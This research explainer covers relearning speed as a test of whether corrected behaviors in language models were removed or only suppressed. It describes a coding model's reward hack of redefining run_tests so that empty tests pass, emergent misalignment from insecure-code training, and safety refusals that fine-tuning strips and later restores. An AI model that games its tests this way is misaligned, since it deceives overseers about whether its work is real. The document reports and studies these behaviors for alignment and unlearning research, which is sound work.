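# Relearning speed as a test of whether a trained behavior was removed or suppressed

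## What a relearning test measures

In a relearning test, researchers retrain a machine-learning model on a behavior it no longer shows and measure how much training it takes to bring the behavior back. They use the test on language models after earlier training has made an unwanted behavior disappear. If the behavior returns almost at once, it may only have been suppressed, but removal is more plausible if relearning takes as long as the original learning did. The idea comes from the study of human memory, where people often relearn a list of words they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it.

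### A hack learned, corrected and retrained

When a coding model is trained by reinforcement learning (RL), it writes answers, a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a common form of RL for language models, samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. Researchers have deliberately built a flaw into a training environment for the small open model Qwen3-4B. A function called run_tests checks the model's code against known results, but if that code defines its own run_tests, the new definition overwrites the real one. An answer with an empty run_tests then passes every check even if it doesn't solve the problem.

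A reward hack is an output that earns high reward without doing the intended task. The proxy reward is the flawed score used in training. The gold reward is a score that measures the intended task, for instance from a complete set of tests that the model's code cannot access. The exploit rate is the share of test prompts on which the model uses the hack.

In the learning stage, the exploit rate stays low until the model happens to find the exploit, then climbs as RL rewards each repetition. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, recorded this pattern in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model that they trained with GRPO on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Hacking became sustained,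 defined as an exploit rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, after about 164 steps.

To correct the hacking, developers can fix the tests so that the hack no longer earns reward, or subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a monitor detects it. They can also use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, in this case honest ones. (Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model.) The exploit rate drops, often quickly, and then levels off. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model that was hacking 40% of the time to the gold reward, the rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%.

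The floor is sometimes higher. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying how reward hacking emerges, penalties and changed prompts each brought the exploit rate of a hack-prone 7-billion-parameter model below 20%. The prompts worked faster, but performance on the real task kept improving only with the penalties. The remaining exploit rate matters for the next stage because RL can only reward hacks that the model still produces occasionally.

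In the retraining stage, the tester returns the corrected model to the environment that rewards overwriting and measures how soon the exploit rate rises. When Beigi and colleagues restored their flawed tests after 80 steps of gold reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A tester can also retrain the model by SFT on examples of the hack, though the two kinds of retraining may not measure the same thing.

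### Suppressed or removed

When a corrected model no longer hacks, the behavior may have been either suppressed or removed. It is suppressed if the weights still hold most of what produced it. In the coding example, the model might retain everything it learned about overwriting run_tests, plus a small adjustment that steers it away from doing so. The behavior is removed if the weights no longer hold what produced it, so the model would have to learn it again from scratch.

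Much of the work on this distinction comes from machine unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or examples while keeping the rest. An unlearning method typically uses a forget set, the data whose effect the model should lose, and a retain set, the data whose effect it should keep. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that the term now covers two goals: removing the effect of training data from the model, and keeping certain content out of its outputs. Only the first goal has an agreed "gold standard", which is to train a new model from scratch without the data. That is usually too expensive, so developers alter the existing model and then need a way to find out what that did.

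A corrected model's outputs are a poor guide to whether the old behavior was removed or suppressed. Correction trains the model to produce good outputs, so it will produce them whether or not the mechanism behind the old behavior is intact. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this point with an experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until almost no difference remained. As a control, they trained a third model from random weights to imitate the oracle in the same way.

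All three models now behaved nearly alike. The researchers then fine-tuned each of them on Korean for 500 steps, and the formerly bilingual model picked the language up much faster than the other two. The control model had also imitated the oracle but relearned at about the oracle's pace, so the formerly bilingual model's speed came from the weights it had before the imitation began. The experiment tested only whether small models had lost a language, which is different from a large model losing a habit learned through RL. It does show that a near-perfect match in behavior can leave a difference that only further training exposes.

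*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a strict definition of removing a fact from a model. The mutual information between the unlearned weights and the fact must be zero, which means that knowing one does not help predict the other. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the model would have learned that year instead. If unlearning had removed the fact, the weights afterwards would not differ in any predictable way between the two cases.

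Deeb and Roger limit the definition to answers that are practically impossible to guess. This limit matters for reward hacks because a capable coding model might work out from general knowledge, without drawing on its earlier hacking, that it can overwrite a function. It is therefore harder to say that a trick like this has been removed than to say that a fact such as a date has been.

### Measures of relearning speed

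The most common measure counts the training steps or examples that the model needs to reach a chosen threshold. Deeb and Roger describe two measures from the unlearning literature, the number of fine-tuning steps needed to restore accuracy on the lost material and the accuracy that returns after training on only a few samples of it. Testers evaluate a model only at intervals, so they often have to estimate when it crosses the threshold. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models that had lost their first language, measured accuracy every 100 steps and drew a straight line between the two nearest readings. If an exploit rate were 20% at step 100 and 30% at step 200, this method would put the 25% crossing at step 150.

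A threshold is easy to understand but somewhat arbitrary, and a run that never reaches it yields no number. The alternative is to fix the amount of retraining and measure the exploit rate at the end. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, uses this type of measure. It applies the same relearning to an unlearned model and to one trained only on the retain set, then compares how far each recovers. Many of the unlearned models regained the material faster than the retain-only model did.

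A tester can use the whole curve by measuring the area under it, which adds up the exploit rate over retraining. A model that returns to hacking early has a larger area than one that returns late, even if both end at the same level. But the area depends on when the tester stops retraining, and a long plateau at the end can make an early difference small relative to the total.

These measures can disagree about the same pair of models. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, and then trained it on other facts until it had partly forgotten the first set. A comparison version had seen the same names and answers but never the pairing between them. When Zhou trained both versions on the pairings, the one that had once known them gained a lead in probability that peaked at around two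 updates and had nearly vanished by sixteen.

Measuring only after sixteen updates would therefore have shown almost no effect of the earlier learning. Zhou instead averaged the gain in log-odds (a rescaled probability) after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, which gives more weight to early learning than the ordinary area under the curve would.

The result also depends on the retraining settings. A higher learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, can bring a behavior back sooner or damage the model. Lee and colleagues ran their relearning at several learning rates and took the strongest recovery at each number of steps, reasoning that a determined attacker would find the best setting. Someone who wants to know what ordinary further training would do has less reason to use the strongest recovery.

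### Ebbinghaus and the savings formula

The method goes back to *Memory* (1885) by the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who wanted to measure what remains of a memory that a person can no longer recall. A recall test shows only whether someone can recite a list, so it cannot show whether more remains of one forgotten list than of another. Ebbinghaus therefore learned the material again and compared the effort with that of the first learning. He held that the first learning leaves "hidden but yet existent dispositions", which the second strengthens, and that the effort saved the second time measures them.

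Ebbinghaus, the only subject, learned series of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them without error, then relearned them after intervals of 19 minutes to 31 days. Relearning took 58% less work than the first learning after 19 minutes, 33.7% less after a day, and about a fifth less after a month. He forgot quickly at first, then so slowly that he expected to forget the series completely only after an indefinitely long time.

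The share of effort that relearning spares is now known as savings:

savings = (original effort − relearning effort) / original effort

If a model first needed 100 training steps to reach a given exploit rate, and after correction needs 40 to reach it again, savings are (100 − 40) / 100, or 60%. Savings are zero if relearning took as long as the original learning, and 100% if the model needed no retraining. A negative value would mean that the correction had made the behavior harder to acquire than it was at the start. The coding model of Beigi and colleagues took 164 steps the first time and 22 the second, so its savings were about 87%.

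*Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2023) shows when that figure would equal the fraction of the hack that survived correction. Suppose that the strength of a memory grows by a constant amount v with each unit of study, so that L units bring it to the required strength vL. After a delay, a fraction f of that strength remains. Relearning has to supply the rest, vL(1 − f), which takes L(1 − f) units of study. Savings are then (L − L(1 − f)) / L = f. On these assumptions, 60% savings mean that 60% of the memory's strength survived, whatever its initial strength.

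The derivation assumes that learning is linear. Murre and Chessa find that Ebbinghaus's own data fit this assumption very well, but they accept that comparing savings of different sizes isn't meaningful without it. Reward hacking looks far from linear. In the run that Beigi and colleagues describe, most of the rise in hacking came in the final sixty steps of training. A fairly small remnant of the behavior could therefore save most of the original steps if it carried the model past the slow beginning. The 87% is a real saving in training time, but it doesn't show that 87% of what the model learned is still in the weights.

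Faster relearning can also come from general practice at the task. People who memorize nonsense syllables get better at memorizing them, so part of the improvement on a second attempt comes from practice rather than memory of the particular list. Ebbinghaus practiced at length before his experiments to reduce this effect. A coding model's first 164 training steps likewise include whatever it learned about the problems and the answer format, as well as the hack.

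To remove this general benefit, Zhou used a comparison version that had already encountered the names and answers but not their pairings. The remaining benefit was much smaller: the version that had previously learned the facts needed about 0.7 fewer updates per fact than the roughly four needed to teach a wholly new one, a saving of about 18%. The 18% and 87% figures come from different tasks and comparisons, so they can't be used to judge which model retained more, but they do show how much the choice of comparison could matter.

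There are four views on what relearning results can show. The first is that fast relearning is good evidence that correction only suppressed the behavior and left its basis in the weights. The second is that speed alone does not show what the model kept, since it may relearn quickly for reasons that have little to do with the old hack. The third, more practical view is that a behavior that comes back after a little training is dangerous whatever the weights contain. The fourth is that "removed" has no clear meaning for a model whose pretraining data, the vast amount of text it was first trained on, included the behavior before anyone rewarded the model for hacking.

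## The case that fast relearning shows suppression

The argument that fast relearning suggests suppression starts with the fact that training changes a model gradually. Each step moves the weights slightly in a direction that reduces the current error. A complicated behavior takes many steps because the model has to develop internal features that support it. To overwrite run_tests, for instance, a coding model needs both some representation of how the grader will check its answer and a tendency to act on it. If the overwriting comes back in a small fraction of the original steps, retraining had little time to rebuild those features. More likely, the features were still there and retraining only reconnected them to the output.

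We might also expect correction to leave the old features in place, because it acts on the model's outputs. If a small adjustment to the weights is enough to make the outputs right, little error remains to drive further change. Removing the old features would take extra changes to the weights, which the training does nothing to encourage.

Speed alone would make suppression a plausible guess. Unlearning researchers found the case persuasive because of two further kinds of evidence. In some experiments, the model recovered material that wasn't in the retraining data. Another experiment compared the relearning model with one that gave the same outputs but had never learned the material.

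### Answers missing from the retraining data

A model retrained on the data it was meant to forget may just be learning that data again. Hu, Fu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) by retraining unlearned models on related data that left out the answers. In one experiment, they started with Phi-1.5, a small open model that had learned 200 questions and answers about ten invented authors. They unlearned all 200 with gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse to make the given text less likely. They then chose one book by each author and retrained the model only on material that never mentioned those books.

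One of the invented authors had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, the model completed the list of his books with "Tensor Law" instead of "Le Petit Sultan". The retraining data named only "Promise by the Seine", yet the retrained model again gave "Le Petit Sultan". In a second experiment, a Llama 2 model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books recovered the name "Hermione Granger" after retraining on excerpts that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger".

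In both experiments, the missing words returned in more than 70% of tests when the unlearning had been light. The rate fell as unlearning went further, which fits the idea that relearning depends on how much is left, although heavier unlearning can also damage a model in general. More retraining did not always raise the rate. In the experiment with invented authors, the rate dropped after about 40 steps of retraining.

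Hu and colleagues also tested hazardous knowledge, using questions from WMDP, a benchmark on biosecurity and cybersecurity. They retrained on general paragraphs based on public articles and checked that none directly answered a test question. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The original model, zephyr-7b-beta, averaged 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered the average to 1–1.7, and retraining raised it to 5.1–5.2. Part of that rise may be restored fluency, since the unlearned models produced broken text in at least some cases. The invented book titles are better evidence because fluency alone would not enable a model to produce them.

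To see why related data could have this effect, the researchers tested a simpler case. They trained a Llama 2 model to memorize sequences of common first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then unlearned the sequences until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on sequences cut off at "Anthony", so the retraining data never included "Mark". When the original data had repeated the pair seven times, the model produced it again in 8% of tests after 7 retraining steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. The rate reached only 23% when the pair had appeared three times, and the pair never returned when it had appeared once.

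Their explanation is that this kind of unlearning makes each word less likely given the words before it, but does not remove the association between the words. Raising the probability of "Anthony" therefore also raises the probability of "Mark". The effect weakened as the retraining text became less related. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, a list of women's names did so 20% of the time, and gibberish 9% of the time. Even the recoveries after gibberish must have come from information already in the model, because gibberish contains nothing about the pair.

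The results also varied with the unlearning method and how the model was tested. RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on the forget set, was harder to undo. Retraining restored the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions but not to complete sentences on the same subjects. Deeb and Roger later ran a stricter test, using facts that the model could not infer from the retraining data.

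### Four kinds of forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied relearning to a wider range of methods and settings. They call forgetting reversible if brief retraining, on a dataset no larger than the forget set, restores accuracy on the forget set to nearly its original level. They call it catastrophic if unlearning also ruins accuracy on the retain set. This gives four combinations, and unlearning aims for forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

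Most of their experiments used Yi-6B, an open language model, and a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. After a single unlearning request, relearning often nearly restored the model. For two of the methods, accuracy on the forget set recovered to about 77%, compared with 78.9% originally. The researchers then made 100 requests in a row, which caused much more damage. The table shows the results for gradient ascent and training on random labels, each at a low and a high learning rate.

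| Unlearning method (100 requests) | Learning rate | Forget / retain accuracy after unlearning | Forget / retain accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 78.9% / 65.5% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 9.1% / 6.2% | 80.0% / 65.0% |
| Random labels | 0.000005 | 0.1% / 0.4% | 80.8% / 65.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00003 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.1% / 1.8% |
| Random labels | 0.00003 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 4.3% / 2.8% |

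The most instructive pair is the two random-label models. Before relearning, both scored practically zero on everything, so their accuracy was indistinguishable. After relearning, one had recovered completely and the other hardly at all. The model that recovered also did so on the retain set, even though it was retrained only on the forget set. The two sets contain similar kinds of text, but it would be surprising if brief retraining on one had taught the model the other from nothing.

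Measurements inside the models agreed with this. For each layer, the researchers calculated how far the activations had drifted along the two directions in which they originally varied most. The average drift on the forget set was about 12 after gradient ascent at the low learning rate and about 133 at the high rate. The researchers measured this before any relearning, and only the model with the smaller drift recovered. This evidence is useful support for the suppression view because it doesn't depend on relearning speed. But it compares a recoverable model with one that had lost nearly all its abilities, a much cruder difference than whether one habit survived.

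Xu and colleagues found no irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting in their main experiments. Retraining on as little as 10% of the forget set restored performance. They found a possible case only when they combined an unlearning method that changes selected influential weights with weaker retraining, on either half the retain set or unrelated text. In the retain-set test, unlearning lowered accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining raised it only to 46.9%. In the unrelated-text test, stronger unlearning left accuracy at 27.8%, and retraining raised it to 31.5%.

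The researchers are right to call this result only "seemingly irreversible", because neither retraining set included any of the forgotten material, which had restored the other models fastest. The unlearning had also lowered accuracy on the retain set by 10 to 14 percentage points, so it was not very precise.

*Suppression is not Deletion* studied a behavior closer to a learned coding habit. It tested whether four unlearning methods could make coding models lose outdated ways of calling software libraries. After unlearning, linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations) could still distinguish outdated calls from current ones as well as before. A small amount of fine-tuning then brought the outdated calls back, in two model families and for two libraries.

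### The oracle-matching experiment

A skeptic could still say that these unlearning methods were just poor, and that a better one would remove what it targeted. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving the model an ideal target to imitate. Besides the experiment with English and Korean, they ran a version with arithmetic:

1. They trained a reference model for 1,000 steps on English text and on problems in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.
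2. They trained an oracle for 1,000 steps on the same mixture, but with more English text in place of the multiplication and division.
3. They trained the reference model to match the oracle on all four kinds of problem, until the difference between their outputs was close to zero.
4. They gave the same matching training to a model that started from random weights.
5. They retrained all three models on multiplication and division for 500 steps, at several learning rates.

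The former reference model quickly regained multiplication and division. The oracle and the model that started from random weights were both much slower. This held at every learning rate. The language version gave the same result, using models of 100 million parameters trained on a billion tokens (word pieces) per language.

The training reduced the KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between the probabilities that the two models assigned to possible next tokens. A slight remaining preference for correct products would therefore have increased this gap, even if both models gave the same answers.

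Because of its comparison models, this is the clearest evidence that models can behave the same but retain different capabilities. As in the language version, the model that started from random weights learned slowly, which rules out the matching itself as the cause of fast relearning. The arithmetic version also rules out the amount of earlier training, since the reference model and the oracle had both trained for 1,000 steps before the matching began. The fast learner differed in starting from weights that had been trained to multiply and divide.

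The experiment also shows why correction can stall. As the outputs converged, the training signal shrank toward zero, while something that helped with multiplication remained in the weights. Correcting a reward hacker by RL puts far less pressure on the weights than oracle matching does, because RL scores whole answers that the model happens to produce, while oracle matching compares probabilities token by token. If oracle matching could not remove an old ability, there is little reason to expect a penalty on detected hacks to do so.

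Lee and colleagues then replaced the oracle with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. They trained new models from random weights to imitate these. The new models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on data without the forbidden material. So the outputs had not passed on whatever made relearning fast. It had stayed behind in the old weights. (The same researchers' UNDO method builds on this by imitating an unlearned model with a partly randomized copy of itself.)

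### Safety training that comes back

The same reasoning applies in reverse to good behavior that later training has apparently destroyed. For example, developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and further fine-tuning can undo this. If the refusals return after very little training, that suggests the fine-tuning had suppressed them.

An example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad output makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then gave some malicious or unethical answers to questions unrelated to code. They then trained this model on secure code, and 35 steps with four examples each reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training it on correct health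 advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, even though health advice has little to do with test questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

The researchers' explanation fits suppression. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, and found one they call a "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and turning it down reduced the misalignment. They suggest that the model had learned a range of personas in pretraining and that training on insecure code amplified the bad ones. If they are right, the ordinary persona was never lost, so a little good data could bring it back.

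By the same reasoning, the toxic persona probably survived the re-alignment too, and some of the results support this. The model re-aligned on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one re-aligned on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misaligned behavior had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in an unrelated domain mainly suppresses the general misalignment, and warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

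Refusals can return after even less training. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then trained them for ten passes on a single example of a refusal. The harmful training raised the share of harmful test requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 1.5% to 95.5%, and the refusal training lowered it to zero. For Mistral 7B, the share rose from 23.6% to 98.5% and then fell to 16.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 12.1% to 98.8% and then fell to 10.0%. Ten passes were also enough to restore refusals in Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and after harmful training on 10 to 1,000 examples.

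One example may be enough to restore refusal because refusal seems to depend on only a few of the directions in which training can change the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that the weight changes from training on one general refusal would largely overlap with those from training on a set of 256. Adjusting the weights along 20 directions returned safety to its earlier level.

These recoveries are weaker evidence of suppression than they look. All three models ended up answering fewer harmful requests than they had at the start, so the example did more than restore the old behavior. The result also depended on which example was used. The researchers selected theirs from 256 candidates, and a refusal to write malware still left Llama 2 answering 16.4% of harmful requests. Refusing is also simple and formulaic, so a capable model might learn it from one example without any earlier safety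 training. Ruling this out would require giving the same example to a model that had never had safety training.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that earlier safety training has effects that remain after later fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training with either 256 or about 10,000 examples, after which neither version answered any of the harmful test requests. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the share of harmful requests answered to 85.7% for the first version and 59.6% for the second. Ten safety examples brought that share back to zero, and 50 were enough to do so even after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples.

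Guo and colleagues also tried to restore refusals without changing the weights, by starting each reply with an apology such as "I'm sorry". This reduced the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with less safety training, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with more. Almost any language model might follow an apology with a refusal, but the apology worked much better on the version with more safety training, so some of that training had probably survived. They also found that a signal for refusal still grew through the later layers of the fine-tuned model, but a signal for compliance rose earlier and ended up stronger.

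*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that pruning neurons related to reasoning was enough to restore safe behavior in the reasoning model R1. Pruning adds no new weights and teaches the model nothing, so whatever produced the safe behavior must already have been in the model.

Recovery is not always this easy. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) undid the safety training of several models with different fine-tuning methods and then tried to restore it. Many of the models became safer again by similar amounts. But the repair sometimes made a model less safe if its safety training had been undone with DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, or IA3, which adjusts only a small number of parameters. How easily a lost behavior returns therefore depends partly on the kind of training that undid it.

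## The case that speed alone does not show what was kept

A fast return is evidence of suppression only if a removed behavior would have come back more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suppressed hack returns within 30 training steps in 90% of cases and a removed one in 10%. A tester who started at even odds and saw the hack return that quickly should then be 90% confident of suppression. If removed hacks also return within 30 steps in 60% of cases, the same result justifies only 60% confidence. The objection to relearning speed is that testers rarely know how fast a removed behavior would return, and there are several reasons why it might be fast:

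- The behavior may be easy to learn, so that any capable model would pick it up in a few steps.
- Earlier training may have made the model a faster learner in general, even of things it has never done.
- The retraining data may restore a format, such as a way of phrasing answers, that brings the behavior back with it.
- The model may acquire the behavior by a new route that makes no use of whatever produced it before.

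None of these explanations rules out suppression. A model could have kept half of an old hack and also become a faster learner, and its relearning time would then reflect both.

### Relearning time without a baseline

Deeb and Roger accept that quick recovery is some evidence that unlearning failed to remove knowledge, but they object that relearning time has no reliable baseline. If a model recovers a set of facts in 50 steps, a tester cannot tell whether the facts were hidden or gone without knowing how long a model with no trace of them would have taken. The time the model first took to learn the facts cannot serve as that baseline, because of the practice effect that Ebbinghaus tried to reduce.

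Deeb and Roger also worry about "reteaching" the facts during the test, so they retrain the model on some facts and test it on others. They think relearning time instead measures whether someone could, with little effort, make the model useful again at the unlearned task.

Keeping the test questions out of the retraining data may not be enough. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors from TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark. TOFU is newer than Phi-1.5, so the model could not have known the authors. Its accuracy on other questions from the set still rose significantly. The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations, meaning patterns in the data that help a model choose the right answer without knowing it. A tester could easily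 mistake the same improvement in an unlearned model for recovered knowledge.

The scoring method also affected the result. Feng and colleagues retrained models that had unlearned hazardous biology and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The models roughly regained their original accuracy when scored by which answer letter had the highest probability, but some recovered much less when scored by the probability of the answer's text.

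These problems are most serious for multiple-choice tests. Lucky guessing cannot explain the invented book titles that Hu and colleagues recovered from their unlearned models.

Some material is also so easy to learn that earlier knowledge saves little time. Zhou's invented facts took only about four updates to teach from scratch. A tester who saw a model relearn one in three updates might think the model had known it all along. Reward hacks probably vary a lot in how easy they are to learn. The 164 steps in Beigi and colleagues' first run suggest that their hacks were not trivial for RL to find, but a stronger model might need far fewer.

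### Models that learn everything faster

Training can change a model's plasticity, which is how quickly it learns tasks it has never seen. Schulz (2026) studied this in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, using a design from animal research in which two animals receive the same outcomes but only one controls them.

Schulz used pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The copies had already learned to answer B and then A in a text game where they chose A or B twice. One copy in each pair had a 90% chance of a reward after that sequence and a 10% chance after any other. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, Schulz kept only the weights and trained both copies on a new version of the game with different answer letters.

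In separate runs, the new game rewarded each of the four possible sequences. Practice on the old sequence could explain a speed advantage for the copy with control on that sequence, but not on its reversal or on the two sequences that repeat one answer.

The copies with control improved more than their twins in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points of expected reward (after a small penalty for one of the answers). The advantage was 5.4 points on the old sequence and averaged about 3.6 on the other three. So roughly two-thirds of what looked like relearning on the old sequence also appeared on sequences that the earlier game had not favored. On the two repeated sequences, the copies with control started slightly behind their twins, but after four updates they were 10 and 12 points more likely to give the right sequence.

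The result for the reversed sequence is less secure. Schulz repeated the experiment from eight newly trained starting models and found an overall advantage of 3.0 points. The advantage on the reversal was only 0.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. All the copies had practiced the reversal in a separate exercise, which may have left little room for a difference.

For relearning tests, the most relevant comparison is with copies that did no reward learning. The copies with control gained 3.8 points more than these, and copies trained to imitate the same answers without the rewards gained 3.4 points more, so most of the benefit could have come from practicing consistent answers.

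A second experiment removed this difference by training both copies in each of 16 pairs on the same prewritten answers and giving them the same number of rewards. Only one copy's rewards followed a rule. In every pair, that copy was faster to learn a new task with a different format and three answers in a row. Its advantage averaged 8.7 points.

A reward hacker has also had training that reliably rewarded one kind of answer. It might therefore learn any newly rewarded trick faster than a model without such training, even if correction had removed the old hack completely. How much faster is unclear. Schulz trained only part of each model on simple games, did not include a correction stage, and measured gains in points rather than steps saved. In the first experiment, both copies reached the same level within 16 updates. An effect this size probably would not explain a hack that returns seven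 times as fast as the model first learned it, but it could explain a small difference between two models.

### Retraining data in the old format

Even when a model has kept part of a trained behavior, how quickly the behavior returns can depend more on the retraining data than on how much was kept. Hu and colleagues found that closely related text worked best for relearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that similar sentence structure mattered more than a shared topic.

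The experiment started with a Llama 2 model trained on the invented authors in TOFU and made it unlearn ten of them. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as birthplace and date of birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors. The other set asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions.

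The researchers measured the structural similarity of two sentences by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. The questions about different authors averaged 0.45 in similarity to the test questions, and those about the same authors averaged 0.23. The table shows how often the models produced the forgotten names in one comparison. The last column is for a model that had never learned about the ten authors.

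| Retraining steps | Unlearned model, same authors | Unlearned model, same question form | Never-taught model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The questions about the same authors did not bring the forgotten names back as answers, even though the questions contained those names. The last column shows that the model had not learned the names from the retraining data. They must therefore have survived unlearning, which is also good evidence for suppression. But a tester who used only the questions about the same authors would have seen no recovery and might have concluded that the names were gone.

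Yoon and colleagues' explanation for this is that unlearning suppressed the answers' shared stock phrases, such as "The full name of the author is", more than the names themselves. When the researchers supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time. Retraining on similar questions restored the opening, and the model then gave the name. When they instead paraphrased the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, the model lost the names more thoroughly. After 50 steps of this unlearning, retraining on similar questions no longer brought them back.

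The same pattern appeared with knowledge from pretraining. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, passages about Harry Potter restored little of that knowledge, even though they answered five of the ten test questions at least in part. Similar trivia about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored much more.

A third test used a passage about an enzyme called ACE. The researchers kept its sentence structure but replaced the key terms with unrelated words. Retraining on the altered passage almost fully restored the forgotten information after about 24 steps. The altered passage still mentioned ACE by name, so the test did not completely separate structure from topic.

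For a reward hacker, the layout of a coding problem or the habit of writing test functions might play the same role as a stock phrase. Retraining on problems in the old layout could bring overwriting back quickly, while retraining on a different layout might make the same model look thoroughly corrected. A tester comparing two models would therefore need to retrain both on the same data, and would learn more by trying several formats.

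### Recovery with the suppressing edit still in place

A suppressed behavior can return without the change that suppressed it being undone. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) found this in a case where the suppressing change was known exactly. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), by contrast, proposes that unlearning adds an inhibitor that blocks many facts at once, and that retraining on a few of those facts removes it.

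Activation steering strengthens or weakens a behavior by shifting a model's internal activations along a direction associated with it. Glass and colleagues built such a shift into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To suppress refusals in the three Llama models, they replaced each relevant weight matrix W with

W′ = W − d dᵀ W

where d is a vector of length 1 that points in the refusal direction. The edit deletes the part of the matrix's output that lies along d. The other two models received a weaker version, adjusted layer by layer.

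The researchers then fine-tuned all five models on 262,144 examples of general instructions and answers. They estimated that about 0.1% of the answers, or roughly 260, were refusals. The edit had cut the average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 90% to 6%, and fine-tuning raised it to 61%. SOLAR-10.7B's rate fell from 60% to 4%, then rose to 62%.

Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any of the 20 runs, which included another type of training and a second edited behavior. Fine-tuning changed the weights about three times as much along the refusal direction as along a random one. But these changes were nearly at right angles to the pattern that the edit had deleted, so they did not restore it.

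One possible explanation is that the old mechanism stayed blocked and the models learned from the refusals in the training data to refuse by other means. If so, a behavior can return without its old mechanism, and its return would be poor evidence that the mechanism had survived.

The other reading is that the edit left most of the old basis for refusal untouched. To refuse a harmful request, a model must recognize the harm and know how to decline. Both abilities may have survived outside the deleted direction, and training on a few hundred refusals could have reconnected them. The edit would then have suppressed refusal without removing most of what produced it, so finding the edit still intact after retraining would not be evidence against suppression.

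Glass and colleagues did not trace the mechanism and leave open whether the models reused existing circuits or built new ones. The small number of refusals in the data makes reuse plausible, but those examples may also have taught refusal directly. The same fine-tuning raised the refusal rate of the unedited SOLAR model from 60% to 79%. Neither this study nor the one-example repairs of Zhang and colleagues included a comparison with a model that had no safety training. Glass and colleagues also measured refusals only at the end of fine-tuning, so their results bear on what a recovery means but do not show how fast it happened.

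### The reply: better controls

Those who take fast relearning as evidence of suppression can accept most of these objections and argue for better controls rather than dropping the test. One control is to train a never-hacked model on the same hack, since it will also learn quickly if the hack is easy. Another is to train the corrected model on an unrelated trick, which it should also learn faster if it has become a faster learner in general. Deeb and Roger expect other fine-tuning tests for hidden knowledge to agree closely with theirs.

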